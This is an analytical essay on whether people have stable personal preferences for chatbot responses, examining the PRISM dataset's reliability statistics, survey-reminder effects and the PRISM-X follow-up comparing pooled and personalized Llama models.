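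For most of the 12 features, the conversation component was as large as the personal one or larger. The conversation component isn't all noise, since people may have good reasons to want different things from different conversations. Participants as a group gave length more weight when their own message was long or the topic was controversial. Someone who always writes long messages could therefore seem to have a lasting taste for long answers. When Chen and colleagues accounted for these effects, the personal component for length barely changed.

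These estimates also show roughly how much lasting taste contributes to the ratings. Length and ratings are both in standard deviations, so lasting differences in the weight on length account for about 0.17², or 3%, of the variation in ratings within conversations. Lasting differences in the weights on all five features together account for about 7% if their effects don't overlap. Effects that everyone shares, including those of the model and screen position, account for about a quarter. The remaining two-thirds or so includes conversation deviations, noise, and tastes for anything the 12 features miss, such as a response's political stance. PRISM has too few repeated ratings to separate these.

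### How many people prefer shorter responses

Chen and colleagues don't report how many people have a negative weight on length, meaning that they prefer shorter responses. If personal weights follow a normal distribution, the share is about 9%, because zero is 1.35 standard deviations (0.23/0.17) below the average.

The 9% depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution of weights. Rouder and Haaf (2021), in *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, point out that two populations can have the same average and spread even though everyone leans the same way in one and a minority leans the opposite way in the other. All three populations below have an average weight of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17.

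| Population | Personal weights on length | Share who prefer shorter responses |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans the same way | Half have 0.06, half have 0.40 | 0% |
| Bell curve | Spread smoothly around 0.23 | 9%, most of them only slightly |
| Separate minority | 90% have 0.29, 10% have −0.28 | 10%, all of them strongly |

A developer would have much more reason to personalize length for the third population than for the second. In the second, the people who prefer shorter responses have an average weight of only −0.08.

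The same calculation gives an implausible result for coherence. On the original rating scale, coherence has an average weight of 1.58 points and a standard deviation of 2.72 between people. If the weights followed a bell curve, 28% of people would prefer responses with more defects, such as sentences that stop halfway. Few people are likely to want that, so either the weights don't follow a bell curve or the coherence measure also picks up something that people like.

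### Detecting differences without knowing who has them

Researchers can be confident that people's preferences differ and still know almost nothing about any one person's. In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, half choose a long response over a short one 55% of the time, and the other half do so 45% of the time. If each person chose twice, about 50.5% would make the same choice both times, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent. Chance would rarely produce an excess that large among so many people, so researchers could conclude that tastes differ. But if they used each person's first choice to guess the second, they would be right only 50.5% of the time.

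Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in PRISM. To test whether the personal component for length could have arisen by chance, they simulated 100 datasets in which people had no lasting differences in how they weighted length. The test statistic was 103 in the real data and at most 5.7 in the simulations.

They then estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations. If the estimates were precise, people with a high weight in one half would also have a high weight in the other. The correlation between the two halves averaged just 0.021 across features and was 0.018 for length.

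The correlation would likely be low even if people had lasting differences. When Chen and colleagues simulated people with lasting differences as large as the model had estimated, the two halves correlated at 0.044 for length and less for every other feature. Without lasting differences, the correlation for length was 0.001. With about 1,400 people, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.03, so the observed 0.018 is compatible with lasting differences of the estimated size and with none. It is evidence against much larger differences, because doubling the estimated differences raised the simulated correlation for length to 0.133.

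A correlation of 0.044 means that real differences make up only 4.4% of the variation in people's estimated weights. The standard deviation of the error is about 4.7 times that of the real differences, or roughly 0.8 compared with 0.17. Someone whose true weight is 0.23 could easily get an estimate of −0.5 or 1.0. Almost 40% of people would get a negative estimate and appear to prefer shorter responses, even if nobody did.

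The same problem arises in psychological experiments. In a Stroop test, people name the colour in which a word appears, and they usually take longer if the word spells a different colour. Rouder and Haaf reanalysed a study of 121 people in which nine were faster when the word spelled a different colour. Once they allowed for noise, the data favoured, by about six to one, the explanation that everyone was truly slower.

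### How many conversations one person would need

Recruiting more people makes the estimated spread of tastes more precise, but it doesn't make any one person's estimate less noisy. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, illustrate this with people's tendency to believe statements they have seen before. Each person's score is the difference between their average ratings of repeated and new statements. Its reliability is

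γ² / (γ² + 2/L),

where L is the number of statements of each kind that a person rates, and γ is the standard deviation of the real differences between people divided by that of the noise in one rating. If γ is 0.2, ten statements of each kind give a reliability of 0.17, and 50 give 0.50. The number of people doesn't appear in the formula.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough estimate of how many conversations PRISM would need from each person. The simulated reliability of 0.044 for length is for half a person's conversations, or about three, since the median participant had six. A reliability of 0.5 would take about 22 times as many (0.956/0.044), or roughly 65 conversations, and a reliability of 0.8 would take about 260.

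Changes in people's taste from one conversation to the next cause little of the error. Over three conversations, they contribute a variance of 0.17²/3, or about 0.01, to a total error variance of about 0.6. The rest comes from other things that affect ratings, such as whether a response is correct or takes the rater's side in an argument.

Researchers could therefore measure these weights much more reliably by designing the comparisons. For example, they could show people a long and a short version of the same answer, so that fewer other differences affect the choice. If a single conversation perfectly revealed the weight a person put on length in that conversation, the reliability would be 0.5, because the personal and conversation components are equally large.

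The figure of 65 also applies only to weights estimated for each person separately. Other people's answers can help if tastes follow a few common patterns. In one of the datasets that Higashi analysed, 1,682 people repeatedly arranged 20 faces on a screen by how similar they seemed. A model trained on other participants described each new person with four numbers. The numbers calculated from two separate sets of a person's arrangements agreed well (intraclass correlation 0.77). In another dataset, people picked the odd one out of three faces. Using 20 of a person's choices raised the accuracy of predictions about the rest from 58.8% to 65.0%.

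Face judgments are a much easier case than PRISM. Participants in the arrangement study each completed about 50 trials with a fixed set of faces, whereas PRISM participants wrote their own prompts and had at most seven conversations.

A better statistical model can't always compensate for noisy data. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, examined 24 tasks similar to the Stroop test and found that the noise in a single trial was about eight times as large as the real differences between people. In a simulation with typical amounts of data, a true correlation of 0.78 between two tasks appeared to be 0.33. Models like the one Chen and colleagues used removed much of this bias but left the estimates very imprecise.

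### Predicting choices in new conversations

Chen and colleagues also tested whether information about a person helped predict which of two responses that person would rate higher in a conversation the model hadn't seen. A pooled model, which uses the same weights for everybody, was right for 65.8% of pairs. The table shows how accuracy changed when they added personal information or replaced the pooled model with a more flexible one.

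| Change to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add the person's feature weights from other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Add the person's liking for particular AI models | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add the person's written feedback on other conversations | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add the priorities the person stated in a survey | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
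| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The largest gain from personal information was 0.13 percentage points, or 13 more correct predictions per 10,000. Even that may be partly luck, because the intervals don't account for the number of comparisons. Adding demographics made the predictions worse, probably because the model learned patterns that didn't hold for new people.

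Such a small gain doesn't show that people want the same things. A rough calculation shows what to expect if Chen and colleagues' estimates of the differences are correct. If predicted and actual ratings have a correlation of ρ and both follow bell curves, the predictions order a pair correctly with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

An accuracy of 65.8% corresponds to a ρ of 0.48, so the pooled model explains about 23% of the variation in ratings. Knowing each person's lasting weight on length exactly would explain another 3% and raise accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. But weights estimated from five other conversations have a reliability of only about 0.07, so the expected gain drops to about 0.08 points. The test couldn't distinguish a gain that small from zero.

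Personal weights slightly reduced the error in predicting ratings. They may have improved predictions of how much better one response was than the other, without changing which one was predicted to be better.

Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, explain more generally why a model with personal weights can describe existing data well yet predict poorly. Suppose half of a population picks the first of two options 90% of the time and the other half picks it 10% of the time. For someone whose choices we haven't seen, the best forecast is 50%, the same as if everyone were indifferent. Knowing that people differ improves the forecast only after we have seen that person choose. If they picked the first option, the chance that they will pick it again is 82%.

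Hess and van Cranenburgh studied two datasets of repeated choices. Allowing for personal differences improved the models' fit, and over 90% of that improvement came from explaining why one person's choices resemble each other. This doesn't help predict a single choice by a stranger. In one dataset, a model with personal differences fitted the data far better than one without them, but gave a lower average probability to the options that new people chose (0.739 compared with 0.778). The model with personal differences did better when both models could use a person's earlier choices. Chen and colleagues' test did use earlier choices, but those in PRISM are much less informative about a person than those in the 90/10 example.

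### Weak points in the evidence

The evidence for lasting differences depends on a model that assumes bell curves. Chen and colleagues also used a simpler method with fewer assumptions. They randomly split each person's conversations in half, calculated the covariance across people between the weights from the two halves, and averaged the results over 50 splits. For length, this gave a variance between people of 5.9 squared rating points, with a 95% interval from −10.2 to 19.9. The interval includes zero, so this method can't confirm that people differ in their taste for length. The main model's estimate in the same units is 4.39², or 19.3, near the top of the interval. If the true variance were 5.9, the bell-curve calculation would put the share of people who prefer shorter responses at about 1% instead of 9%.

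The simulations don't show which estimate is closer, because Chen and colleagues generated the data from the same kind of model they were testing. Hess and van Cranenburgh show that such a model may exaggerate differences between people when it assumes the wrong distribution of tastes, because a wider spread helps account for how consistent each person is. *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models* (Hess and Train, 2011) tested several estimation methods on simulated choices. When both differences between people and changes within a person were present, only the slowest method separated them adequately.

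Participants' own comments are separate evidence that some of the differences are real. People whose feedback on earlier conversations asked for shorter rather than longer responses gave length less weight in later ones. But this explains only a small part of the estimated differences. A one-standard-deviation change in requests across a person's other conversations went with a 0.78-point change in their weight on length, which accounts for about 3% of the main model's variance. This share may be small partly because the software missed roughly four-fifths of the requests. Puzzlingly, requests showed no clear link to the weight on length in the conversation they were about.

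The survey that participants completed before their conversations also supports this. Participants who considered a quality such as creativity or safety relatively important tended to give higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong in it. The link disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with a different quality. They also found no clear link when they measured the same qualities from the text, perhaps because most of those measures barely matched what participants perceived.

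Participants may put a lasting weight on length for reasons other than liking long responses. They tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative, so some may have been rewarding information. Others may have used length as a shortcut to avoid reading closely.

The range of response lengths in PRISM was also narrow. Kirk and colleagues told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly to keep length from influencing preferences, and the median response in Chen and colleagues' sample had 57 words. About 13% of the responses stopped mid-sentence because they reached a limit. Someone who prefers 80 words to 40 may still dislike an answer of 800, so the results are weak evidence about preferences for the much longer answers that chatbots often give. The models also date from 2023, and the faults that people won't tolerate may be different in newer ones.

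Finally, the personal component may include moods, such as being impatient with long answers that day. The PRISM task, including the survey, took 70 minutes on average, so many participants probably finished it in one sitting.

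## PRISM participants two years later

A stable personal preference should last beyond a single session. Researchers brought back 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants in September 2025, about 22 months after they first rated chatbot responses, for a follow-up experiment called PRISM-X, published in May 2026. The returning participants came from 52 countries and resembled the original group in age, gender and education. They had much more experience with chatbots by then, and the share who used one every day had risen from 5% to 32%.

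### Agreeing with an old answer

In 2023, participants described in their own words how an AI should always behave. In 2025, they reread their descriptions and responded to the statement "The answer I gave in the previous study still represents my preferences." Of the 530 participants, 488 (92.0%) agreed or strongly agreed. All 530 could then edit their descriptions to match their current preferences, and 248 (46.8%) did.

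The 248 participants who edited their descriptions changed an average of 121 characters, or roughly 20 words. The researchers describe this as small, but a short edit can reverse an instruction, such as replacing "brief" with "detailed". The edits ranged from correcting spelling to dropping or replacing rules. At least 206 of the 248 had just agreed that the description still represented their preferences, since only 42 people had not agreed.

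The researchers also grouped the topics in the descriptions into 20 clusters. Only one cluster, a desire for personalized guidance, became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. But this comparison was bound to find stability, because the 2025 descriptions were edited copies of the 2023 ones. The 282 people who changed nothing contributed identical text to both years, even if they would have written something different from scratch.

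### How reminders can create stability

Long-running surveys often remind people of their previous answer, a technique called dependent interviewing. An interviewer might mention the job someone had last year and ask whether they still have it. This prevents false changes, such as when someone describes the same job in different words, but people may accept the reminder without checking it.

*Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* (Eggs and Jäckle, 2015) examines a German survey in which interviewers accidentally gave 393 households a false reminder of an earlier answer. The households had reported that their welfare payments had ended, but interviewers told them they had reported still receiving payments. A large proportion didn't object. People with more complicated benefit histories were more likely to accept the false reminder, so difficulty remembering was probably a major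 cause. The paper also describes an American survey in which interviewers told 610 people that their last answer about welfare was the opposite of what they had actually said. Only a third corrected the error.

Those questions were about facts. People may accept a preference even more easily, because there is no event to remember and a description of ideal AI behaviour usually sounds reasonable. In Wu's experiment, most participants didn't notice when they were explaining a choice they hadn't made.

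Question wording can also affect how many people report a change. Al Baghal (2016), in *The Impact of Dependent Interviewing Wording and Survey Factors*, found that more people initially reported a change when asked "Has that changed?" than when asked "Is that still the same?" This happened only in face-to-face interviews, and the difference largely disappeared after a follow-up question about respondents' current situation. PRISM-X participants answered online, so its "still represents" wording may have had little effect. However, Al Baghal notes that people often form attitudes when asked about them, which makes attitudes more sensitive to wording than facts about people's lives.

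Jäckle and Eckman checked survey answers against official records and found that reminding people of their earlier answer and then asking "Is that still the case?" gave the most accurate data on change. The inconsistency that a reminder removes is mostly error in reports of welfare payments, but researchers studying preferences want to measure that inconsistency, and a reminder hides it.

Some descriptions are also so general that almost anyone could agree with them. One participant wrote that people are stronger when they work together. That person may well believe this for life, but it barely helps predict which chatbot response they would choose. Researchers could measure this effect by showing each participant a stranger's description as well as their own. If 85% agreed with the stranger's, the 92% would be weak evidence of lasting differences between people.

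A better test of stability would be to ask the 2023 question again without a reminder, then show participants both answers and ask about any differences. Lugtig and Lensvelt-Mulders (2014), in *Evaluating the Effect of Dependent Interviewing on the Quality of Measures*, tested showing people their earlier answer before or after the question, using income reports in a Dutch survey. Showing it first carried some risk to data quality, but asking first and checking afterwards didn't. For preferences, the unprompted answer would show how much people's descriptions vary, and the follow-up would help explain why. Someone who mentioned honesty in 2023 but not in 2025 may have stopped caring about it, or may have taken it for granted.

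### Ratings and rankings from the same trial

PRISM-X participants also tried four chatbots without knowing which was which. Each person completed four trials: one on any topic, one on emotional wellbeing, one on their values and one on something controversial. They wrote an opening message, picked their favourite of the four responses, and chatted with all four models for two minutes. Then they ranked the models and rated each from 0 to 100.

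The researchers checked whether each person's ratings put the models in the same order as their ranking. They used Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs that two orderings agree and disagree on:

tau = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / total pairs.

Suppose someone ranks four models A, B, C, D from best to worst, then rates A at 70, B at 80, C at 50 and D at 40. The two orderings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on A and B, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. It would be 1 if the orderings were identical, −1 if one were the reverse of the other, and about 0 on average if they were random.

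The mean tau between rankings and ratings was 0.57, which means they agreed on about 78% of pairs if nobody gave two models the same rating. The top choice matched in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. Tied ratings would lower both measures even when a person's answers don't conflict, because someone who rates two models at 70 must still rank one above the other.

These figures measure how much participants' answers varied between two question formats, not how much they changed over time. Participants gave the ratings just after the rankings, about the same conversations, so memory, a passing mood or one unusually good response could make the two match. The 68.8% therefore can't be compared with the 68.0% in the three-day retest, where people chose between two responses and had time to forget their first choice.

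A habit of favouring one screen position may also have raised the match slightly, since participants gave the top rank to the model in the last position in 28.6% of trials instead of the expected 25%.

People's actions matched their stated preferences less well. After reading the opening responses, they replied first to the model they preferred on the other measures only about 30–39% of the time. The first reply may be a poor measure of preference, since people can reply first to a response they want to argue with.

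The match between ratings and rankings shows that a trial contains information about the person's preferences that a simulation can miss. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a participant's profile and the transcripts of their four conversations, and asked it to rank the models as that person would. GPT-4o identified the person's favourite in 40.1% of trials. On average, its rankings closely matched the models' overall popularity, although it reversed the top two.

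### Tuning a model to one person or to everyone

The top two were the models that the researchers had trained on the 2023 ratings. All four chatbots used versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model:

- **Base:** a small Llama model with no further training.
- **Pooled:** the same model trained on everyone's ratings together.
- **Personal:** the same model trained on those ratings, but with a short numerical profile for each person.
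- **Prompted:** a small or larger Llama model with written information about the person in its instructions. Some versions included the person's own 2023 description.

On a 100-point scale, participants rated the personal model 5.78 points higher than the base model and the pooled model 4.33 points higher. The personal model scored 1.46 points above the pooled model, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.8. The prompted model scored 3.61 points below the base model, partly because its responses were shorter. Participants may still have agreed with their old descriptions, but these models couldn't use them to write responses the participants preferred.

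The personal model also had only a small advantage on other measures. Participants picked its opening response in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%. After the full conversations, they ranked the personal model above the pooled one 51% of the time.

Technical failures make the 1.46-point difference less certain. In about 6.7% of conversations, participants saw an error message instead of a response, and the pooled model failed most often. A failure on the first turn lowered a rating by about 56 points. The main analysis adjusted for failures, and the researchers also ran an analysis without the affected data. The table shows points above the base model, with the last column calculated from their results.

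| Treatment of failures | Pooled | Personal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust for failures (main analysis) | 4.33 | 5.78 | 1.46 |
| Leave out failed conversations | 5.33 | 6.23 | 0.90 |
| Leave out trials with any failure | 5.55 | 6.23 | 0.68 |
| Leave out people with any failure | 5.79 | 6.20 | 0.41 |

The last three differences are too small to distinguish from zero. However, opening choices favoured the personal model under every treatment of failures, so the model may have had a real but slight advantage.

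The two models also had different training objectives, so even a real advantage might not come from knowing the person's tastes. The researchers could have checked this by giving each participant a model with someone else's profile. If participants liked that model as much as the one with their own profile, the advantage would not come from knowing their tastes.

### Explanations for the small gain

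People may have few lasting differences in what they want from a chatbot. The researchers suggest that most users benefit from preferences they share, which would explain why the pooled model did so well.

Their own results suggest that some differences persisted from one trial to the next. In a statistical model of how often people ranked the prompted chatbot first, a typical participant had about a 14% chance of doing so in any trial. The chance was 27% for someone one standard deviation more favourable to it and 7% for someone one standard deviation less favourable. If people's tendencies follow the bell curve the model assumes, about 9% of the disagreement over whether this chatbot came first is stable. Some of this may reflect how well the written instructions described each person, and the trials were too close together to rule out a passing mood.

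Another explanation is that PRISM has too little data about each person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which tests a newer personalization method, uses all of each PRISM user's data because there are so few conversations. For another dataset, it caps the training data at 100 or 150 comparisons for most users. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) kept PRISM comparisons where personal taste was likely to matter and AI judges disagreed, which left a median of 22 per person. Even 22 overstates the amount of data, because rating four responses to one message produces six comparisons. With histories this short, Chen and colleagues couldn't estimate individual tastes reliably.

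The method may also have been too weak. The personal model had only 8 billion parameters, and it built its profiles from ten clusters of users, so it could easily miss tastes that didn't fit any cluster. The researchers also told the models to answer in around 50 words, which left little room to satisfy different tastes in length or detail. Researchers could test the method by training it on simulated people with strong, known preferences and checking whether it recovers those preferences.

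The researchers raise the possibility that the pooled model had already adapted to individuals without a profile. If someone returned with the same interests and writing style as in 2023, the model could have used those cues to respond in a way that similar people had liked. If it did, a small difference between the two models would underestimate how much people's tastes differ.

Finally, participants' preferences may have changed since 2023. Their personal profiles would then be out of date, while the pooled model could still benefit from preferences that most people share. However, Chen and colleagues found that personal information barely improved predictions even for other conversations from the original study, so the gain could be small even if tastes hadn't changed. The PRISM-X team could test this directly by checking whether the personal model predicts 2023 ratings left out of its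 training better than the pooled model does. If it was much better in 2023 but only slightly better in 2025, changed preferences would be a more likely explanation.

### The missing retest

The researchers did not ask participants to re-rate the responses they had judged in 2023. Doing so would have measured test-retest agreement over 22 months, long enough for most people to forget their original ratings. If other participants had also judged the same pairs, the researchers could have estimated how much of the disagreement was stable personal difference.

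Repeating only five pairs per person would have produced 2,650 repeat judgments, enough to measure the overall retest rate to within about two percentage points. The estimate would have been somewhat less precise if some people were much more consistent than others.

Participants' rankings of the responses would be more informative than their raw scores. People who have since used better chatbots might rate every 2023 response lower while still preferring the same one in each pair. The researchers would also need to leave out questions whose correct answers had changed, such as who holds a political office.

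To separate noise from real changes of mind, the researchers could also repeat some of the pairs a week later. Suppose people made the same choice 70% of the time after a week and 67% of the time after 22 months. Nearly all the changed answers would then be noise, because the longer gap added only three percentage points. If the rate instead fell to 55% after 22 months, many people's preferences would have changed, and a chatbot tuned to their old ratings would need new ratings.
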